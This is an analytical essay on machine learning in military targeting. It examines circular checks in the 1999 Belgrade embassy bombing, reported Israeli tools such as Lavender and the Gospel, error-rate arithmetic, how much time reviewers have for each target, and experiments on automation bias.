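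RUSI noted that the military had not described what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree. It expected that commanders would want several human sources to cross-check a recommendation, which would occupy many analysts and use up some of the time the software saved. Independent confirmation takes far more work than copying an existing answer because somebody has to obtain a new observation.

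### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The Americans said they had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a military agency about 300 metres away. No machine learning was involved, but the case is still the best public example of a target passing several checks that amounted to a single check.

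The CIA had put this target forward, which it didn't normally do, at a time when commanders were looking for more targets. Tenet (1999) explained what went wrong in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to Congress as the agency's director. Intelligence officers had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates. They consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None showed the directorate, or the embassy where it then stood.

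An officer therefore estimated the position. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), an American under secretary of state's explanation to the Chinese government, describes the method. The officer took the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed that the buildings there had the same numbers. Soldiers use this kind of technique to find their rough position in the field. It works in a city only if parallel streets are numbered alike, but in Belgrade they weren't, and the lines led to the embassy.

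Staff then checked the location against several databases to see whether any protected site stood there or nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, some four miles away. Pickering said they all agreed because the target database and the "no-hit" list, his term for the no-strike list, "were not independently constructed", and staff had copied the outdated address from one to another.

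If three offices each compile their own list of embassies, and each has a 10% chance of missing a move, all three will miss the same move about one time in a thousand. That rises to one time in ten if two of the offices copy the third. The staff who checked the Belgrade target had several databases, but these protected them no better than a single database would have against missing the embassy's move.

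Tenet testified that the military's database reviews only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered in the database. He called this "a circular process". It could have caught a typing error, but not a building recorded in the wrong place.

Some of the evidence was independent but still didn't help. Satellite pictures showed no flags, seals or other markings, and reviewers took this as a sign that the building wasn't an embassy. But from above, an embassy without visible markings looks like any other office building, so the pictures would have looked much the same either way. In the earlier calculation, they would multiply the odds by roughly one. The pictures did show a sports facility nearby, and according to the transcript of Tenet's hearing, planners chose to attack around midnight so that nobody would be in it.

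Evidence that could have exposed the error was easy to find. The embassy's address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but no one had copied it into the databases. Pickering said that nobody consulted the people who knew where the Chinese embassy was, because nobody was looking for it. Each reviewer asked whether the directorate was a worthwhile target and what stood near it, but none asked how the CIA had located it.

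One intelligence officer did have doubts. He had come across the proposal by chance and remembered seeing information, some years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples and said so. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory, but he left for a training course before passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the aircraft was already on its way. Officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters but still belonged to it and was a legitimate target.

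He was recalling information he had seen years before the faulty map work, so his recollection didn't depend on that work, and he was right that the building had been mislocated. Under a rule that counted agreeing sources, his doubts would have had no weight, since several databases showed no problem and he was the only person who objected. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, pointed out at the hearing that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, that wouldn't have shown the system worked, because he had learned of the target by accident.

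Hamre (1999), in his testimony as deputy defence secretary, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, blamed the lack of any record in the target folder of how the analyst had located the building. He believed that senior officers would have questioned the method if they had seen it. He suggested recording the method in future folders and setting a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for unmistakable targets such as oil refineries. Tenet wanted people who had seen the place themselves to help validate urban targets. American officials also promised to report embassy moves and to ask other governments where their buildings were, which would bring in information from outside the existing databases.

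Hamre added that, of the more than 900 targets struck, this was the only one that staff had misidentified while developing it. That record is a reason not to conclude that the whole bank was unsound, and it helps explain why nobody noticed how weak the checks were. A circular check gives the right answer whenever the original entry is right, and Pickering said the many correct locations had given everyone high confidence in the procedure.

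The ICTY committee found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but recommended against an investigation. It thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had supplied the wrong information. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

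Many people in China have never accepted that NATO's bombing of a Chinese embassy was an accident. *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024), in the Columbia Journalism Review, traces the dispute. In 1999 The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, citing senior military and intelligence sources, claimed that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying communications for the Yugoslav army. The American government denied it. Two of the reporters told the BBC in 2019 that they stood by the story.

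Tenet, Pickering, Hamre and the tribunal's committee all describe an accident, but they are not independent sources. Hamre told the hearing that he was working from the same evidence as Pickering, and the committee relied mainly on public documents and assumed that NATO countries had given honest explanations. The New York Times reporter Steven Lee Myers drew on thirty interviews and leaked documents. He found more mistakes than officials had admitted and no evidence of intent, and he told CJR that no other journalist had since been able to confirm the claims in The Observer and Politiken. His work supports the official account better than another official statement could, although some of the people he interviewed may have known only what they had learned from the same internal inquiry.

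## What machine learning does in a target bank, and what it was expected to do

Before the Chinese embassy was mistakenly bombed, an officer worked out the intended target's position by hand, and other staff then looked up the location in several databases. Software can now do both tasks in seconds. Israel's military wanted such software mainly because people couldn't find targets fast enough to keep a target bank full during a war. According to RUSI, the military set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers and analysts so that it would no longer run short of targets once fighting began.

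### The "human bottleneck"

Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, made the best-known case for automating this work. He wrote it as a book during a sabbatical at an American defence university and published it under the pen name Y.S. *The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S., 2021) opens with the October 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which a gunman killed 11 people. He was not on any watch list, though he had posted a threat online an hour earlier. Sariel imagines a system that detects an unfamiliar phone at the synagogue, recognises the man's face in the car park, connects him to his earlier posts and his gun licence, and alerts the police. He thinks even 20,000 analysts could not have built that profile. But he also writes that a machine "can't understand context" and could not have predicted the threat by itself, so he wants people and machines to work as a team.

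The pattern in this example is easier to see in hindsight. Many Americans have a gun licence and post angry messages about migrants, and hardly any of them attack anyone. A system that flagged them all would mostly flag people who never attack anyone, just as most of the people flagged in the previous section's invented town were civilians.

Sariel applied the same idea to war. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes his complaint about a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and deciding whether to approve them. However many people an army assigns to the task, he wrote, it "still cannot produce enough targets per day". He proposed a "target machine" that could supply tens of thousands of targets, while people would still decide whether to attack.

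Those two positions are hard to combine. If approval is part of the bottleneck, faster software only moves the queue from the analysts who find targets to the officers who approve them. The army then needs more officers or quicker approvals. Sharma, in an article for an Indian defence institute, describes another of the book's images, in which an "intelligence factory" that creates targets has to be connected to a "fire factory" that attacks them. The image implies that the two should run at the same speed.

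### Pictures, conversations and records

Most of the software in a target bank does narrower jobs than Sariel's machine. Cameras, radar and phone networks produce raw data that must be sorted before anyone can use it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that people couldn't sort the volume of data Israel collects by hand, and that automation also avoids the errors that tired analysts make.

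Developers train a model to detect objects in images by giving it thousands of pictures in which people have marked tanks, launchers or freshly dug earth. The model then marks similar shapes in new satellite pictures or drone video, usually with a label and a confidence figure. It can miss a tank covered by snow or netting, and it can mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. Software can also compare pictures taken years apart. A former Israeli military leader told The Washington Post that this cut the search for buried launchers and new tunnels from a week to 30 minutes. But a change in a field shows only that somebody has been digging there.

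The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023) describes Maven as a suite of tools run through the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which collects far more imagery than its analysts can search.

Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tried it in exercises. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30%. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models, so these figures are a poor guide to the version American planners had when the war with Iran began. Only a newer test under stated conditions could show how accurate Maven is now.

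A recognition rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a model searches pictures of 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. If it finds 60% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks, it will mark 12 tanks and about 100 vehicles that are not tanks. About 11% of the vehicles it marks will be tanks.

Models that process intercepted calls and messages take in speech or text and produce a transcript, a translation, or a label such as "mentions weapons". They do worst with slang, dialect and code. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and early Israeli software couldn't tell those conversations from ones about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person told the Post. A strict filter misses conversations about bombs, and a loose one swamps analysts with talk about fruit. Mistranslations can also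 do harm later, because an analyst who reads only the translation can't notice them.

To link records, software compares names, phone numbers, addresses, photographs and contacts from different databases, estimates which belong to the same person, and combines them into a single profile. It can wrongly merge two people who share a name, or split one person between two profiles because he has changed his number. Links also go out of date. One of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife.

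Israel reportedly uses another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", to alert staff when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), a technical and legal analysis of four Israeli tools, confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. Such an alert depends on linking the person to a phone and the phone to a house. Human Rights Watch considers both links too weak for targeting, because people in a war zone swap devices and a position worked out from phone masts or GPS isn't accurate enough on its own for a precise strike.

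### How Lavender scores people

According to +972 Magazine, whose reporters spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.

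Sariel's book lists features that could raise a person's rating in his target machine, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months, or moving house often. The Post's sources gave nearly the same list for Lavender and added being named in Hamas files. Either the book describes Lavender closely or some of those sources had read the book, so the two lists may not be independent evidence.

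An officer of Unit 8200 explained the method in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He did not call the system Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method is positive-unlabelled learning. Developers begin with a list of known operatives and a much larger group of people who are not on it. Most of the larger group are civilians, but it also includes every fighter whom nobody has identified yet. The developers train a model to tell the two groups apart, so the model estimates how likely a person with a certain pattern of calls, contacts and moves is to be on the list. They then have to convert this figure:

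*chance of being a fighter = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all fighters who are on the list*

Suppose the model gives a man in the invented town a 20% chance of being on the list. If the list names 50 of the town's 200 fighters, it covers 25% of them, and the man has an 80% chance of being a fighter. If the town has only 100 fighters, the list covers half of them and his chance is 40%. An intelligence service that doesn't know how many fighters there are can't tell which figure is right. It can still use the model to rank people by how closely they resemble known operatives.

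The formula also works only if the listed fighters are typical of all fighters, and in Gaza they probably weren't. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. A model trained mostly on commanders would give higher scores to people who live and communicate like commanders. It might give a low score to a young fighter who rarely used a phone and a high score to a busy civilian official.

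The list itself can also be wrong. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers. He didn't regard these employees as militants, and worried that the model would pick out other civilians who communicated in the same way. Other officers said that Lavender did sometimes flag police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. The last two errors come from linking records and would occur even if the scoring were perfect.

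The IDF describes Lavender much more modestly, as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. In a 2024 statement reported in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the military went further and said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives".

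That is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which the senior officer publicly described a system that scores people. He said that his unit had used it to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021, and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. The military may mean that a score is just a suggestion and that only an analyst can identify an operative. Or a separate program may produce the scores and Lavender may only store them.

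### What the 10% error measures

Four of +972's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. One source, B., said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on the threshold for marking someone. The military denied that such a "kill list" existed.

The sources also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then reportedly approved much wider use of the results. Because the staff checked only people the system had flagged, the 10% is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (the false discovery rate), not the share of all civilians who were flagged (the false positive rate).

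If Lavender's false positive rate had been 10%, it would have flagged more than 220,000 of the roughly 2.26 million people in Gaza who were not militants. That is about six times as many as it reportedly flagged in total.

If 10% of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged, that is 3,700 people, a false positive rate of only about 0.16%. A defender of Lavender could then truthfully say that it cleared more than 99.8% of the civilians in Gaza, even though one in ten of the people it marked for possible attack would be a civilian. For a man on the list, only the one-in-ten figure matters, because it measures how likely he is to have been wrongly flagged.

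There are several reasons to doubt the figure of 3,700. The least important is sampling error. If the staff checked 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The definition of a correct identification matters more. +972 describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", an organisation that also ran Gaza's government, so a policeman might pass it without being a fighter. B. said that the military sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A looser definition would lower the measured error without making the system any better at finding fighters.

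+972 did not report what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same files the system used to produce the scores, their agreement with it would be weak evidence that the scores were right.

The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The invented town, with its 200 fighters and 9,800 civilians, shows how much difference that could make:

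| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 11 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Lower | 130 | 50 | 0.5% | 28% |
| Lowest | 150 | 200 | 2% | 57% |

An error rate is valid only for the threshold at which it was measured. Officers who tested the system at the high threshold would measure a 10% error rate. If they later moved to the lowest threshold, more than half the people flagged would be civilians, and 150 of the 170 people added in the last step would be civilians. Yet the false positive rate, which is the share of all civilians who are flagged, would still be 2%, which sounds harmless.

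The 10% covers only mistakes about whether people belonged to Hamas, which is what the sample tested. It doesn't cover mistakes about who was carrying their phones. According to B., the most common mistake was that the target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger. The 10% also doesn't account for other people in the house.

B. still defended the statistical approach. He trusted it much more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said that the machine did the work coldly. He has a point, because a 10% error rate should be judged against the alternative, and grieving analysts working at great speed would also make mistakes. But none of the sources gave an error rate for people doing the same task, so they couldn't show that Lavender was better.

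### Ranking sites and writing them up

The Gospel does for buildings and other objects roughly what Lavender reportedly does for people. The Post described it as software, built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, that soldiers use to query the shared pool of intelligence and that produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. Mimran, the former legal adviser, told Brumfiel that other systems first gather and classify the data, and that the Gospel comes last and makes a recommendation to an analyst. He said its targets could include individual fighters, while the IDF and +972 mention only objects. The military says that it first used the system in an operation in 2021, and that the Gospel suggests analysts look into objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". RUSI also doubted press reports that the Gospel produces finished targets, and thought it more likely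 that the software processes data that people then use to build a target.

Blaise Misztal's organisation, an American group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, studied the 2021 war and found that the Gospel's early training data had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of sites that analysts had considered and rejected, because the Israeli military hadn't kept them. Rejected sites are especially useful because without them a model can learn what ammunition depots have in common but not what distinguishes them from buildings that merely look like depots. For example, if an analyst had investigated a warehouse with army lorries outside and found that it held only flour, the file would have helped a model to separate flour stores from ammunition stores. Misztal said in 2023 that he hoped the military had fixed this.

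The Gospel can also pass on errors made elsewhere. According to press reports summarised by Human Rights Watch, it lists the family homes of suspected militants as well as tunnels and other military sites. If a man is wrongly suspected, the entry for his house is wrong too, even if its coordinates are accurate.

One weakness of ranking is that the top suggestion may still be a poor target. After an air force has struck the obvious depots, the software will rank whatever remains, and a commander who asks for the next hundred targets will get them whether or not they are any good. To judge their quality, the commander has to look at the scores as well as the order, and a given score has to mean the same thing in the fourth week of a war as it did in the first.

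American planners generate their target lists in the Maven Smart System, which combines several intelligence feeds. Robert Ashley, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, would not discuss any particular tool with Brumfiel, but said that such systems often stack several layers of AI, some to find objects in images and others to sort radio transmissions. He also said that American analysts and commanders make the final decisions about what to strike. Errors can accumulate across these layers. If three layers in a row are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

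Language models can draft the written parts of a record. An analyst would supply the reports on the warehouse and get back a paragraph on its function and importance. The models write fluently even when the evidence is poor, sometimes invent details, and can drop the qualifications on which a legal judgement depends. A report might say that the army stored missiles in the northern half of the building as of March, and the draft might say only that the building stores missiles. The draft would then omit both the date and the farmers' grain, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Anyone who opens a satellite picture can see a false alarm in it, but finding an omission in a summary requires going back to the original reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

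### How much faster, and at producing what

Israeli officials and journalists have published very different estimates of how much faster target production became. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until early 2023, gave both the largest estimate and one of the smallest.

| Who and when | Before | After | Gain | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, 2022 | A year's targets | The same number in "a month or two" | 6 to 12 times | Targets identified, depending on the front |
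| Kochavi, 2023 | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in the May 2021 war | About 730 times | New targets generated, half of them attacked |
| Mimran, 2023 | 50–100 in 300 days, by 20 officers | About 200 in 10–12 days | 50 to 120 times | Targets produced by officers before, suggestions by software after |
| The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 10 in ten days | About 100 in ten days | 10 times | Targets found and approved |

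Kochavi gave his higher figures in an interview, published by Ynetnews as *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He was describing the whole targeting directorate, though people often repeat the figures as a measure of the Gospel. He said the directorate was a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities", and later called it a machine. A new unit of that size would have produced more targets than its predecessors even with old software. He was also comparing an ordinary year with days of open war, when fighters reveal their positions by firing and sensors are concentrated on Gaza.

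Other figures for the same war suggest how much of the output came from the software. The war lasted 11 days, so at 100 targets a day the directorate would have generated 1,100, and the military would have attacked 550. An officer of Unit 8200 said in a lecture that data science had helped to hit 450 targets, reasonably close to that 550. But according to the press reports and military statements that Brumfiel cites, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck came from the Gospel. Mimran's figure of 200 targets in 10 to 12 days may well refer to the same targets.

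Mimran's comparison is also flawed because the officers' 50 to 100 targets had been worked up by people, whereas the system's 200 were suggestions that an analyst still had to examine. If analysts rejected half of the suggestions, the gain would be 25 to 60 times, and the analysts would also have spent time on the ones they rejected.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) is based partly on a briefing at the unit's headquarters that spring. Its figures show a tenfold gain, and they are the most useful because they count targets that the unit both found and approved, before and after 2019. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* reports a similar claim by Kochavi, who told a conference in 2022 that the directorate now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two. A gain of around ten times is therefore the best-supported estimate,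 although it too comes from the military, and nobody outside has checked it.

Even this compares different kinds of target at the two dates. The Jerusalem Post explained that the unit used to reserve its effort for top-tier targets, but could now pursue a low-ranking fighter based on a vague report that he might be found near a small green and orange wall. He and a rocket depot each count as one target, so part of the gain came from accepting targets that the unit would once have ignored.

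A senior intelligence official also told the newspaper that in the first weeks of the Gaza war, 90% of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and intelligence staff were generated and struck "in real-time". On this account, the software did more than refill the bank. Most of these targets were attacked soon after they were discovered instead of spending years in the bank under repeated review, which left much less time for a second source to appear or for anyone to notice a mistake.

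### Warnings inside Unit 8200

Officers had raised doubts about the technology well before October 2023. Two former senior leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found inaccuracies in some of the systems for processing Arabic, which failed to interpret important slang. Two people also described an audit of a language tool whose predictions were less accurate than an officer's would have been, but none of these sources gave figures.

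A tool that is worse than an officer may still be useful as a filter if it reads the thousands of conversations that no officer will ever get to, and someone who knows Arabic well checks what it finds. But under Sariel the unit was cutting its Arabic specialists, according to three people, and it disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. The Arabic specialists were the people best able to catch the errors that the unit's own audits had found. One person said that by October 2023 engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in his book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years.

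Former commanders met to discuss what they saw as a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. Two of them believe the emphasis on technology helped Hamas surprise Israel on 7 October, because junior analysts could no longer easily take warnings to senior commanders. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. This criticism concerns how the unit was run and doesn't show that any algorithm failed. Sariel declined to comment. Misztal recalled that the intelligence division stressed its rigorous systems for checking recommendations when it briefed him in 2021. The IDF maintains that its tools make errors less likely.

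Commanders had little chance of judging this for themselves, because their daily reports did not label which findings came from software. A commander who had heard about the audit couldn't have told which of the translated calls in his reports had gone through the faulty tools. The missing labels also made it harder to learn from mistakes. When a strike hit the wrong place, investigators would have had to trace each finding's origin before they could tell whether the software, the analyst or the original source was at fault.

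## How much checking people can do when recommendations come faster

Faster software doesn't give the people who check its suggestions any more hours in the day. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets a day and an analyst needs 30 minutes to examine each one. That makes 50 hours of work a day, enough to fill an eight-hour shift for a little over six analysts. If they pass half the recommendations, and a senior officer and a lawyer each spend ten minutes on every file that passes, the officer and the lawyer each have more than eight hours of reading. (These figures are invented.)

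If the software doubles its output to 200 recommendations a day, the headquarters can respond in four ways:

| Response | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let a queue form | 100 more files wait each day, so after a week 700 are waiting and a new one waits another seven days | The evidence gets older, and some targets move before anyone opens the file |
| Add staff | Six more analysts start work, with a second officer and a second lawyer | Good analysts take a long time to train |
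| Take fewer recommendations | Officers raise the threshold until the software sends only 100 | Some real targets never reach an analyst |
| Check each one less | Analysts spend 15 minutes on a file | More mistakes get through |

When recommendations arrive faster than staff can check them, analysts will probably spend less time on each file, because they can cut a few minutes from each check without anyone deciding on it or recording it. Letting a queue build up would show in the daily figures, adding analysts would mean finding them, and an officer who raised the threshold for recommending a target would have to tell a commander to expect fewer targets.

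If recommendations come faster but total checking time stays the same, the number of wrong targets that pass can grow faster than the number of recommendations. Suppose 55 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. A 30-minute check catches 50 of the wrong ones, a 15-minute check catches 40, and neither rejects a valid target. At 100 recommendations a day, with 30 minutes for each, five wrong targets get through, or 10% of those that pass. At 200 a day, with 15 minutes for each, 30 get through, or 25%.

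Software can also shorten the check itself by gathering the sources an analyst would otherwise have to find. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. But the comparison covers staff and speed, not the errors each team caught, so it doesn't show whether the 20 people checked as well as the 2,000.

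### Twenty seconds or five hours

One source told +972 Magazine that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising the bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was a man. The Washington Post reported that early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock, and that many of the analysts there took between three minutes and five hours to vet each recommendation from the Gospel and Lavender. In 50 hours of work, staff could check 9,000 people at 20 seconds each, 1,000 targets at three minutes each, or ten at five hours each.

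Both accounts may be right, because they seem to describe different tasks. The analysts in the target centre were deciding whether a suggestion should become a target. The officer who took 20 seconds was making a final check of someone already on a list. According to +972, the army had by then told staff to treat Lavender's judgement almost as an order. The importance of the target also mattered. Another of the magazine's sources said that only a senior commander was worth an officer's time, and that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant.

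*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of American military cadets, calls the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". It suggests that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. Its only citation for this is the Post's article, which does give the longer times but also quotes someone who worked with Lavender saying that staff "sometimes cut all the work". The article therefore doesn't rule out very short checks.

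A shortage of staff may not fully explain a 20-second check. If the 300 soldiers each worked an eight-hour shift, they had 2,400 hours a day between them. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked at its peak would have taken 18,500 hours, or about eight days if they did nothing else. With only a third of the soldiers available, it would have taken a little over three weeks. Spending five hours on each person would have taken all 300 soldiers 77 days. They could therefore conceivably have given everyone a 30-minute check, though not a five-hour one, but even the 30-minute check would have slowed the bombing, so commanders who wanted the targets at once had to accept a shorter one.

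Checking the target's sex catches very few mistakes. Of the mistakes Lavender was known to make, it would stop only those that led to a woman.

A reviewer might approve a wrong recommendation because he has no time to check it, because he has orders to accept it, or because he trusts the machine too much. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* only for the excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues argue that if a military's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Training individual reviewers to be more sceptical wouldn't fix the procedures.

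### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The operators' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but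 the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

In an early study, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

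People with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. The differences are small, though, and the figure for the most knowledgeable relies on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Many participants also had good reason to change their answers, because in practice rounds they got an average of 2.65 out of five right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

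Another early study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found much more deference. It used a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

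When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing. They changed their answers even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. But they never learned whether earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was worthless.

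Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so their experiments can't show whether people would have deferred less to a colleague. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians, and after receiving advice, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. The groups were small and a moral dilemma isn't an identification task, but the result suggests that some of what looks like trust in machines is ordinary willingness to take advice.

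### Cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, they estimated that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The estimates cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

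The cadets also considered how well tested an adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% of the time when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

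According to the study, cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which rounds were counted. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 for the cadets. But there would have been only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of an algorithm in each. If the count included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a correct first answer, many of the "rejections" were people keeping an answer that was already right.

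*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closest to real target review. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His essay gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

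This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it compares trust in software with trust in colleagues, and someone can trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many of its wrong recommendations. The participants also had no order to accept the system's list and no commander like the one B. described to +972, who shouted for more targets. Staff in Gaza may have disliked taking a machine's word and still approved its recommendations within seconds.

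### How closely the experiments resemble target review

Participants in the drone task gave way in most cases, while cadets in the easier aircraft rounds seldom followed wrong advice. Much of this large gap is probably due to whether they could check the answer. The cadets had the evidence in the picture, while participants in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol they had glimpsed. Those who reversed their answers had also been less sure of them, with an average confidence of 49% in the laboratory, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but a reviewer with 20 seconds and no access to the sources is in a similar position to their participants. An analyst with hours and the original reports has a much better chance of resisting a wrong recommendation.

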